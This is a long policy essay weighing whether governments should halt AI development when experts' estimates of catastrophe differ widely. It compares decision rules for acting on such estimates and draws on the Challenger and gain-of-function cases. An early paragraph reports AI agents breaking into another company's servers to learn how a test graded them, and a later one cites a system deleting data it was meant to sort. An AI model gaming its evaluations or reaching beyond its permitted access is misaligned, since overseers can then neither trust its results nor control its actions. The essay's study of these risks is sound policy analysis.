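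The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that an intervention needs an especially strong justification if it responds to harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An industry-wide halt would probably meet the first two conditions even if a legislature voted for it. The paper also concedes that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

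Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views after OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how a test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would get better at hacking. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how the companies run themselves as a way to pace development. They think the danger of cyberattacks calls for urgent action, though they can't yet be certain that AI will favour attackers.

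By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accepted in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they still wanted resilience to become central. They also planned to measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help, and such evidence could change C or D.

### Deciding without a number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to halt AI or let it continue. If the threshold for halting is 2%, an official who lets the work continue is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 2%, unless they have some other reason for letting it continue. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, similarly warns that uncertainty makes it tempting to delay action but that delay has its own risks.

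Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. In a direct reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Drug companies, for example, usually have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

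Their other reason is that restrictions on AI may increase the risk, which would make e negative in the threshold formula. A commenter on the 2024 essay asked how they could be confident about that if nobody can forecast AI risk. The question is fair, because there is no good reference class for the effects of restricting AI either. The same commenter suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high. Early warning systems and whistleblower protection would help in that case too, but they might not be nearly enough.

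Another reader pointed out that the baseline, the risk from AI without any safety work, is hard to estimate. We can calculate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, but AI is dangerous only if people build it, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable because customers want that. A government deciding on a halt doesn't need this baseline, because it can ask for the probability of catastrophe under each of two policies, such as a two-year halt and the present rules.

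Showing that the estimates are unreliable doesn't show that the risk is low. A patient whose cardiologists estimate the risk of a heart attack at 0.1% and 99% should get more tests and perhaps put off running a marathon, rather than conclude that their heart is healthy. If the experts' estimates contain no information, the government is left with whatever it believed beforehand, and it needs a separate argument that the risk is small.

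In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are so high. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is a good reason to do research, which costs little. It is a weaker reason for a halt, and the 0.1 is a guess.

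### Regulating risks that nobody can quantify

Tokson argues that governments have long acted on dangers they could only estimate roughly, such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than these, and that regulation could still be wrong if its likely costs outweigh its benefits. But he thinks uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. When a new technology might cause a catastrophe, he would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This is one of several decision rules that don't require settling on one probability.

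Kapoor and Narayanan seem to follow part of this advice when they call for urgent action against cyberattacks without being certain how serious the problem will become. The Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. Institutions can try several approaches at once, decide in advance which observable harms will trigger a response, and begin with measures that sacrifice little and are easy to reverse. A short halt might be such a measure, but an indefinite halt would not.

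Tokson also argues that extinction by AI is not wholly unprecedented, because it can be divided into parts that each have some precedent. AI already outperforms people in many areas, and some systems have done things their designers did not want, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its earlier level. Tokson would estimate a probability for each part and multiply the results.

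These precedents are evidence that the danger is real, but they don't give a reliable probability. Someone still has to judge how closely a future AI will resemble a faulty sorting program, or how closely humans will resemble the species they wiped out, and A and E would judge very differently. Tokson also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. But the median in the AI Impacts survey was only 5%, and people who reject all such estimates won't be persuaded by another. His main argument doesn't depend on the survey, because a regulator can act on a danger whose size is in dispute.

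### Belief and plausibility

A government could respond to the disagreement by asking for more numbers instead of giving up on them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. Lohn would also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't.

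He explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. At least one side has a star, so your *belief* that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or 17%. The three hidden sides could all have stars too, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, or 67%. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

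An expert's opinion then consists of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be one (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

People can hold the same belief and still state very different probabilities. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptics' initial median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that the two groups could have given these numbers while holding the same belief.

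| | Certain of catastrophe (belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Here the groups agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree on the case against it and on how much they don't know. If that were the real situation, the government should spend its time examining the sceptics' reasons for thinking AI is safe.

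The example probably doesn't describe the real situation, and Lohn doesn't claim that it does. He notes that the sceptics found the concerned group's arguments for expecting a catastrophe weak, so the two groups' beliefs probably differed too. The example also depends on his formula for probability. If we keep each group's beliefs the same but split its ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's becomes 50%, so the ratio falls from 250 to two.

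### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Suppose also that neither admits any ignorance, so they are 85% and 80% certain that there won't be one. To combine them, Lohn multiplies their certainties:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

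Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 32%.

The results change again if the probability that the experts don't assign to catastrophe represents ignorance, or if the government trusts each expert only 30% and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

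| What the experts' 15% and 20% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As in the first two rows, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As in the first two rows, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

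Lohn suggests Yager's rule when the experts conflict because they don't know enough. Both rules assume the experts have separate evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, he instead uses a kind of geometric averaging, which gives a belief of 5.2% in the case where each expert is 30% reliable.

Dempster's 4.2% is what Bayes' rule gives if the two experts have separate evidence and both started at 50%. If they both started at 1%, the same estimates would imply a probability of 81%. Whether the method gives the right answer therefore still depends on where the experts started. The method also gives a strange result when the rest is treated as ignorance, because C/(C + N) turns 15% certainty with no contrary evidence into a probability of 100%.

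The results for the five-expert panel are even more extreme. If no member admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule puts both belief and plausibility at about one in nine billion. Yager's rule, applied to all five at once, gives a belief close to zero and a plausibility of 55%. If the rest of each estimate is treated as ignorance, belief is 55% and plausibility is 100%.

Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce varied and even paradoxical results. He also accepts that experts who can't give an accurate probability may not be able to measure the strength of their evidence accurately either, since they have had less practice at it. His main aim is to help people describe the risk more clearly.

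His two questions are useful for that even if nobody does the arithmetic. C might say 1% because there is strong evidence that AI is safe, or because there is little evidence either way. In the second case, a few good experiments could easily move C's estimate across the threshold, so the government would have more reason to pay for them before deciding.

Belief and plausibility don't by themselves determine when to halt AI. If belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%, both exceed a 2% threshold, but only plausibility exceeds a 10% threshold, and Lohn gives no rule for choosing which of the two to use. Plausibility alone would be a poor guide, because someone who knows nothing about a danger has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100%. A government that acted on plausibility would therefore have to stop almost any activity that nobody had studied.

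## Deciding with the whole range of estimates

Lohn's belief and plausibility give a government a range but no rule for acting on it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules. In each, the government keeps all five estimates as a set of probabilities, works out how each option would turn out if each expert were right, and then compares the options.

The set is worth keeping because an average hides disagreement. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, compare two groups of coin experts. In one group, everybody says the chance of heads is 50%, while in the other, half say it is zero and half say it is 100%. The average is 50% both times, but most people would trust it more in the first case. Similarly, the AI panel's mean is 12.2%, the same as if all five experts had said 12.2%.

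Some philosophers think this shouldn't affect the decision. John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote on climate policy, says that a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to give up on expected value, and that we should estimate the probabilities as best we can.

The table shows the expected losses for a halt that costs 1% of L, the loss from a catastrophe, and removes half the risk.

| If this expert is right | Expected loss if work continues | Expected loss with a halt |
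|---|---|---|
| A (0.01%) | 0.01% of L | 1.005% of L |
| B (0.1%) | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| C (1%) | 1% | 1.5% |
| D (10%) | 10% | 6% |
| E (50%) | 50% | 26% |

### Judging each option by its worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed choosing the option whose worst expected result is the least bad. E's estimate gives the worst result for both options, 50% of L if work continues and 26% of L with a halt, so under this rule the government orders a halt.

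The other four experts have no influence, so the government would still halt if they all lowered their estimates to zero. It would do so even if the harm from halting were almost 25% of L, which is as bad as 200 million deaths if a catastrophe would kill 800 million people.

This rule compares expected losses, not worst outcomes. A catastrophe could happen with or without this halt, so the worst outcome under the halt is a catastrophe plus the losses from halting. A government that compared only worst outcomes would therefore let the work continue, however likely a catastrophe was.

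### Mixing the worst case and the best

A less pessimistic government can give the worst case a weight of a and the best case a weight of 1 − a. For the panel, the expected losses are then

- 50a + 0.01(1 − a) if work continues, and
- 26a + 1.005(1 − a) with a halt,

both as percentages of L. The halt is better if a is more than about 4%. A government can therefore put 95% of the weight on the best case, in which A is right, and still order a halt.

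The mixed rule also doesn't use the estimates of B, C and D, which could be anywhere between A's and E's without changing the result. If E left the panel, D's 10% would become the worst case and a would have to exceed 20%. If E's estimate rose to 99%, an a of 2% would be enough.

The choice of a matters more when a halt is more harmful. If the harm is 10% of L, so that the threshold is 20%, a has to exceed 40% for the government to halt. Bradley and colleagues mention a version that mixes the worst case with the mean instead of the best case, which gives every expert some influence. Under that version, with the same 20% threshold, the government would halt if it put more than about 21% of the weight on the worst case.

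### Penalising disagreement

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) describes a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different answers. The manager has some idea of how credible each expert is, and looking only at the most pessimistic estimate would waste that information. The model uses every estimate but penalises options whose expected results vary a lot from one expert to another.

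Let wᵢ be the weight the government gives expert i, and lᵢ the expected loss from an option if that expert is right. In terms of losses, the government chooses the option with the lowest value of

w₁φ(l₁) + w₂φ(l₂) + … + w₅φ(l₅),

where φ is a function that makes large losses count for more than their size. If φ leaves the losses unchanged, the result is the ordinary expected loss, and the government makes the same decision as it would with the arithmetic mean.

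The mean is 12.2%, so a penalty can change the panel's advice only if the threshold is higher. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 10% of L and halves the risk, which makes the threshold 20%. One simple penalty is to square each loss, average the squares using equal weights, and take the square root.

| Penalty | Loss if work continues | Loss with a halt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% of L | 16.1% of L | Continue |
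| Squared losses | 22.8% | 18.8% | Halt |
| Unlimited (only the worst case counts) | 50% | 35% | Halt |

Raising the losses to a power of about 1.4 instead of 2 would be enough for a halt. To judge whether a penalty is reasonable, the government can ask how much extra expected loss it would accept to avoid the disagreement. With squared losses, it treats continuing as no better than an option whose expected loss all five experts put at 22.8% of L. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, that is about 182 million expected deaths, compared with 98 million using the plain mean. Many people would find the extra 84 million too many to accept.

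The penalty increases E's influence, but the government can still reduce that influence by giving E less weight. With squared losses, the government lets the work continue if E's weight falls from 20% to below about 8% and the others share the rest equally. Under the worst-case rule, the government can only count E's estimate fully or exclude it.

### How disagreement changes climate policy

In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni applied this kind of model to a possible collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat north from the tropics. They used interviews, published in 2007, with 12 leading climate scientists. Two of the scientists put the probability of a collapse at 90% given 6°C of warming by 2100. Three put it at zero for every temperature they considered, and one didn't answer.

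Berger and colleagues gave the experts equal weight and assumed that a collapse would permanently cost 20% of GDP. They added this risk to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, and calculated the best policy for different attitudes to risk and disagreement. Higher numbers in the first two columns mean stronger aversion. When the two numbers are equal, the calculation adds no extra penalty for disagreement.

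| Aversion to risk | Aversion to disagreement | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Social cost of carbon, 2015 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a collapse | | 0% | $17.7 per ton | 3.1°C |
| 0 | 0 | 13.4% | $20.4 | 2.91°C |
| 1 | 1 | 15.3% | $20.8 | 2.89°C |
| 1 | 10 | 18.8% | $21.5 | 2.84°C |
| 10 | 1 | 32.2% | $24.4 | 2.65°C |
| 10 | 10 | 42.4% | $27.0 | 2.50°C |

The social cost of carbon is the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. If aversion to risk and aversion to disagreement both start at 1, raising aversion to disagreement to 10 increases the social cost by only 70 cents, while raising aversion to risk to 10 increases it by $3.60. Disagreement matters more when the possible loss is larger. Its effect on emissions was about one-sixth as large when Berger and colleagues assumed that a collapse would cost 10% of GDP, and more than twice as large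 when they assumed 30%.

A government can adjust its emissions cuts by a few percent, but halting AI is closer to a yes-or-no decision. An adjustment that small would usually leave the decision unchanged and would reverse it only if the two options were nearly equal. An AI catastrophe would also cause a loss far greater than 20% of GDP, and we can't use this climate model to work out how strongly a government should react to disagreement about a loss of that size.

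Berger and colleagues also show that aversion to disagreement doesn't always favour more protection. The effect depends mostly on whether the experts disagree less when the government acts. In the climate data they do, because even the pessimists think a collapse is unlikely if there is little warming. If experts agreed about the danger of high emissions but not about whether cutting them would help, a government that disliked disagreement might cut less.

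For the AI panel, this depends on how much of the risk each expert thinks a halt would remove. The calculations above assume that a halt removes half the risk whichever expert is right, so it also halves the gaps between their estimates. The two groups in the 2023 project on AI risk also moved closer when they assumed an international pause, though probably not only because of the pause. But if some experts think a halt would push development into secret military projects, the disagreement could grow.

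### Requiring wider agreement when more is at stake

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed that the range of estimates a government considers should depend on the stakes. Bradley and colleagues illustrate this by comparing building a nuclear plant near a town with taking a bus without a ticket, both of which carry a small chance of a bad outcome. If everything at stake with the plant were exactly 100,000 times larger than with the bus, expected value and the worst-case rule would each give the same answer for both decisions. Yet most people would want to be surer of the probabilities before building the plant than before taking the bus.

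Hill's model starts with the government's best estimate and surrounds it with wider and wider ranges. The wider the range, the more confident the government is that it contains the right probability. The government then uses the narrowest range in which it has enough confidence, given the stakes. If the best estimate is C's 1%, the panel could give the following ranges.

| Stakes | Range used | All agree on a halt if the threshold is | All agree on continuing if the threshold is |
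|---|---|---|---|
| Low | C (1%) | below 1% | above 1% |
| Medium | B to D (0.1% to 10%) | below 0.1% | above 10% |
| High | A to E (0.01% to 50%) | below 0.01% | above 50% |

With a 2% threshold, the government would reject a very minor halt on C's estimate alone. For an industry-wide halt, it would have to consider the whole panel, whose members disagree. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes a decision-maker in this position as having no determinate preference.

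The government then needs a default. Hill (2018), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, discusses theories in which people who aren't sure which option is best keep to the status quo. If the default is to continue, the government halts only if all five experts support it, so A can block any halt with a threshold above 0.01%. If the default is to halt, E can block any decision to continue unless the threshold is above 50%. For thresholds between 0.01% and 50%, the outcome therefore depends only on the default. Almost every halt considered so far has a threshold in that range, including one that costs 0.1% of L and removes 90% of the risk, and one that costs 10% of L and removes half.

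The right default isn't obvious. AI companies can usually train a new model unless a government stops them, so continuing looks like the status quo. But a new model is also a change from the status quo, like a new medicine. Halting is easier to defend as the default when the halt is short than when it is indefinite.

A government can avoid choosing a default by applying the worst-case rule within the range. It would then order the industry-wide halt because of E, but reject the minor one because C is below 2%. Bradley and colleagues leave the choice of rule open and see Hill's model as a framework that can contain several rules.

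### Reporting a range with a level of confidence

Hill's approach fits the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports its findings. The IPCC often gives a range of probabilities and a separate level of confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. For example, Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, summarises the IPCC's recent estimates of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC has high confidence that the warming is "likely" to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is "very likely" to be below 5°C.

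Bradley and colleagues want the IPCC to answer the same question at several levels of confidence. In their illustration, the chance of more than 6°C of warming is below 10% with medium confidence and below 20% with high confidence. AI experts could do the same, perhaps putting the risk of catastrophe between 0.1% and 10% with medium confidence and between 0.01% and 50% with high confidence. Elected officials, rather than the experts, would then decide how much confidence a halt requires.

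This may be hard to do well. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't apply the proposal coherently and that it might mislead readers. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that "high confidence" may mean different things to different groups of scientists, and that nobody has yet developed a common scale. AI experts would have the same problem, with much less evidence to discuss.

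### Who belongs in the set

The most common complaint about the worst-case rule is that one extreme expert can dictate the outcome. With a 2% threshold, removing E wouldn't change the panel's advice, because D's 10% would become the worst case. But if the harm from a halt were 10% of L, removing E would change the government's decision from halting to continuing. Adding Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, would justify a halt almost as bad as the catastrophe itself, if the halt removed all the risk.

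Defenders of the rule can reply that a government shouldn't include every opinion. Bradley and colleagues warn that a set containing every probability consistent with the evidence will often be very wide and lead to excessive caution. They suggest including only the estimates in which the decision-maker has some confidence. This is sensible, but the real decision then becomes which estimates to include. An official who wants a halt can call E a serious researcher, one who doesn't can call E a crank, and both can say they followed the rule.

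Klibanoff and colleagues also point out that if one government uses a wider set of estimates than another, we can't tell whether it knows less or is more cautious. Their model separates the two by using weights for how credible the experts are and φ for how much the government dislikes disagreement. Anyone can then see how much weight E received and argue about it.

But the weights have to be numbers, and Bradley and colleagues ask why somebody who can't give a precise probability should find it any easier to give precise weights. Hill's model only requires the government to rank the ranges by confidence, but somebody still has to choose the centre. If the government starts from D's 10% instead of C's 1%, the low-stakes decision changes from continuing to halting.

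### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that using a range of probabilities is a mistake. He imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to give a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more natural to give a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still have a precise probability, because there is no good rule for acting on a range.

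Suppose your estimate of the chance that it rained yesterday in a distant town ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. With the first, you lose $10 if it rained and win $15 if it didn't. With the second, you win $15 if it rained and lose $10 if it didn't. If you take both, you gain $5 either way. But each bet has a negative expected value at one end of your range. A permissive rule, which allows any choice that some probability in the range supports, therefore lets you refuse both, although anyone with a single probability would take at least one.

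A government could make a similar mistake with a halt. Suppose a two-year halt costs 0.5% of L each year and removes half the risk, but only if it lasts the full two years. The threshold for starting is 2%, and D and E support the halt. A year later, finishing costs another 0.5% of L, so the threshold is 1%, but A and B still think the halt isn't worth it. A permissive rule lets the government start the halt because D and E support it, then abandon it because A and B oppose it. The government has then lost 0.5% of L without reducing the risk, which is worse than never starting, whichever expert is right. A government with a single probability above 2% would finish the halt unless it learned something new.

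Elga considers several repairs. You could act on the middle of your range, 45%, but it would be odd for evidence too vague to support a precise probability to determine exactly which bets to take. You could narrow your range after refusing the first bet, but refusing a bet is not evidence about whether it will rain. You could make a plan for both bets and keep to it. Elga replies that if you care only about money, you have no reason to treat the second bet differently after refusing the first, because it offers the same money either way.

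That last reply is less convincing when applied to governments. Companies and other countries rely on a government's commitments, so abandoning a halt halfway would itself do harm. A law that sets the length of the halt in advance would make it harder for officials to start and stop.

The worst-case rule doesn't need this repair. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, notes that Elga's argument is against one of the more permissive rules, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule against it. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the bets. If you took the first bet, your worst expected result is a gain of $5 with the second and a loss of $5 without it, so you would take the second. If you refused the first, your worst expected result is a loss of $7.50 with the second and zero without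 it, so you would refuse the second. You can therefore predict that you will take both bets or neither, and since $5 is better than nothing, you take both.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted this but pointed out that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin, and you can win $15 on heads or lose $10 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, so you should take it. But first, a friend offers to tell you whether the coin "matched" yesterday's weather, where heads matches rain and tails matches no rain. You put the probability that it rained anywhere from 10% to 80%. If the coin matched, the probability of heads is the probability of rain, which could be as low as 10%. If it didn't, the probability of heads is the probability of no rain, which could be as low as 20%. Either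 way, the worst case is an expected loss, so you would refuse the bet. Under the worst-case rule, you should therefore pay up to $2.50 to stop your friend from telling you. A government using this rule could have a similar reason to avoid a safety test whose results might widen the range of estimates.

Mahtani objects that the solution to the two bets works only if you can predict what you will do later, but people with vague opinions often decide on a whim and might choose differently five minutes afterwards. This seems an even bigger problem for governments, which can lose an election halfway through a halt. A government that expects its successor to abandon a two-year halt after one year shouldn't start it, even if E is right.

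Elga's argument is a good reason to reject rules that let the government do anything at least one expert supports. It is weaker against the worst-case rule and Klibanoff and colleagues' model if the government decides on the whole course of a halt at once. It also doesn't help the government find the precise probability that Elga says a rational person would have. Two perfectly rational people might still choose 1% and 12%, and then disagree about whether to halt AI.

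### The worst cases of a halt

The rules so far assume that a halt always causes a loss of 1% of L and removes half the risk, and that only the probability of catastrophe is disputed. Experts disagree about those two figures too. Fixing them favours halting, because the worst case for continuing can be very bad while the figures for the halt never get worse.

Suppose a sixth expert, F, joins the panel. F puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if work continues but 55% if the government orders a halt, because the most careful companies would obey and others would carry on in secret. The worst expected loss from continuing is still E's 50% of L. The worst expected loss from a halt is now 56% of L, which is F's 55% plus the 1% lost by halting. Under the worst-case rule, the government therefore now lets the work continue instead of halting it.

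The mixed rule also favours continuing for any value of a, since both the worst case and the best case of continuing are now better than those of a halt. The arithmetic mean still favours a halt, which has an expected loss of 15.3% of L, compared with 16.9% for continuing. A rule that people often recommend as cautious can therefore favour a halt less than averaging does.

A halt could also become permanent, which on Bostrom's assumptions would remove all the risk but lose about 97% of L. If E is right about the danger and an adviser puts the chance of a permanent halt above about 34%, halting has a higher expected loss than continuing, and continuing is again the better choice under the worst-case rule. A government that includes E's estimate in the set needs a reason to leave out Bostrom's 97%, though many people would reject that figure.

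The government should therefore ask every expert for the risk with and without a halt, and for the probability that the halt lasts longer than planned. It can also design the halt so that its worst case is less bad. A permanent ban becomes less likely if the halt ends automatically unless the legislature renews it. If the halt covers every major developer and inspectors can check compliance, F has less reason to expect secret projects.

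## Two earlier decisions made with conflicting risk estimates

Officials have faced conflicting risk estimates before when deciding whether to halt an activity. NASA kept launching the Space Shuttle while its managers and engineers disagreed about the risk by a factor of 1,000, the same as the gap between A and D on the panel. The US government stopped funding certain virus experiments, resumed and then stopped again, and the risk estimates in two scientific papers on those experiments differed by a factor of about 40 million. The Shuttle's later flights showed whose estimate was closer, but nobody knows yet who was right about the viruses.

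### How NASA's managers and engineers estimated the risk

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, on the program's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

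Counts of past failures supported the high estimates. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. Careful inspection and specially selected parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

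NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis, NASA argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also wondered why, if NASA relied on engineering judgment, its managers disagreed so much with its engineers.

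The engineers also disagreed with each other. An independent consultant put the chance of a failure caused by the Shuttle's three main engines at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The managers' view prevailed and the flights continued, but the reviews that cleared each flight relied heavily on the success of earlier ones. The rubber seals in the booster joints were not designed to erode, yet hot gas had eroded some of them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the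 beam shouldn't have cracked at all.

### What 135 flights showed

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in every 68 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

The 24 successful flights before the accident were very weak evidence for the managers' estimate. Even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time. Someone who initially trusted both sides equally should therefore have put only a 56% chance on the managers being right after those flights, and expected to lose a Shuttle about once in 230 launches. After the 25th flight was lost, the odds favored the engineers by almost 800 to 1. Before the accident, the eroded seals were better evidence of the risk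 than the successful flights, because they showed that the boosters weren't working as designed.

The engineers' estimate may have been about right partly by luck. Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its external fuel tank damaged a wing, and Feynman had noted that nobody studied the tank the way they had studied the engines. NASA also redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the risk wasn't the same on every flight. The most pessimistic estimate wasn't always the best, either. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle, but if the chance of a fatal engine failure had been 1% to 2% per flight, there would have been only a 7% to 26% chance of that happening.

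Accepting the higher estimate didn't mean ending the program. NASA flew 110 more times after Challenger, and Feynman asked for honest figures and realistic schedules, not a permanent halt. He thought astronauts, like test pilots, could accept a risk of about 1% if they knew about it. He objected mainly to NASA encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as though the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

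### Two calculations about ferret flu

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed over 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories, one of them run by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, created versions that spread more easily between mammals to learn which mutations health authorities should look for. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work in early 2012, and it lasted more than eight months.

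Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used accident records to estimate the risk of a pandemic. US laboratories working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

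Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because their lowest inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of whom die) give about 17 million deaths. The 17 million figure also fits their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They called the calculation illustrative and said it might be too high, for example because some laboratories are better than standard, or too low, for example because some other countries have weaker safety rules.

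Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same US records but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory, and concluded that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The table breaks down the gap between the two estimates.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier's estimate is lower by a factor of |
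|---|---|---|---|
| Past infections | 4 | Fewer than 1, since none involved a virus | 4 |
| People with access | About 34, the average | 10 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Tenfold reduction | 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | 65% protection | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% protection | 5 |
| Virus shed by a treated, vaccinated worker | No adjustment | Hundredfold reduction | 100 |
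| Quarantine | No adjustment | Hundredfold reduction | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | No adjustment | Spreads half as well | 2 |
| Expected wait for one laboratory | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 33 billion to 400 billion years | 39 million |

Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, multiply to a factor of 100,000. Fouchier gave a reason for each. For example, quarantine would cut a worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most. But he acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well individual safety measures work.

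This disagreement was large enough to matter for almost any decision. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year, while Fouchier's highest implies one expected death every 2,000 years. A laboratory whose work saved 100 lives a year would be far too dangerous by the first estimate but well worth running by the second.

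### What the safeguards have in common

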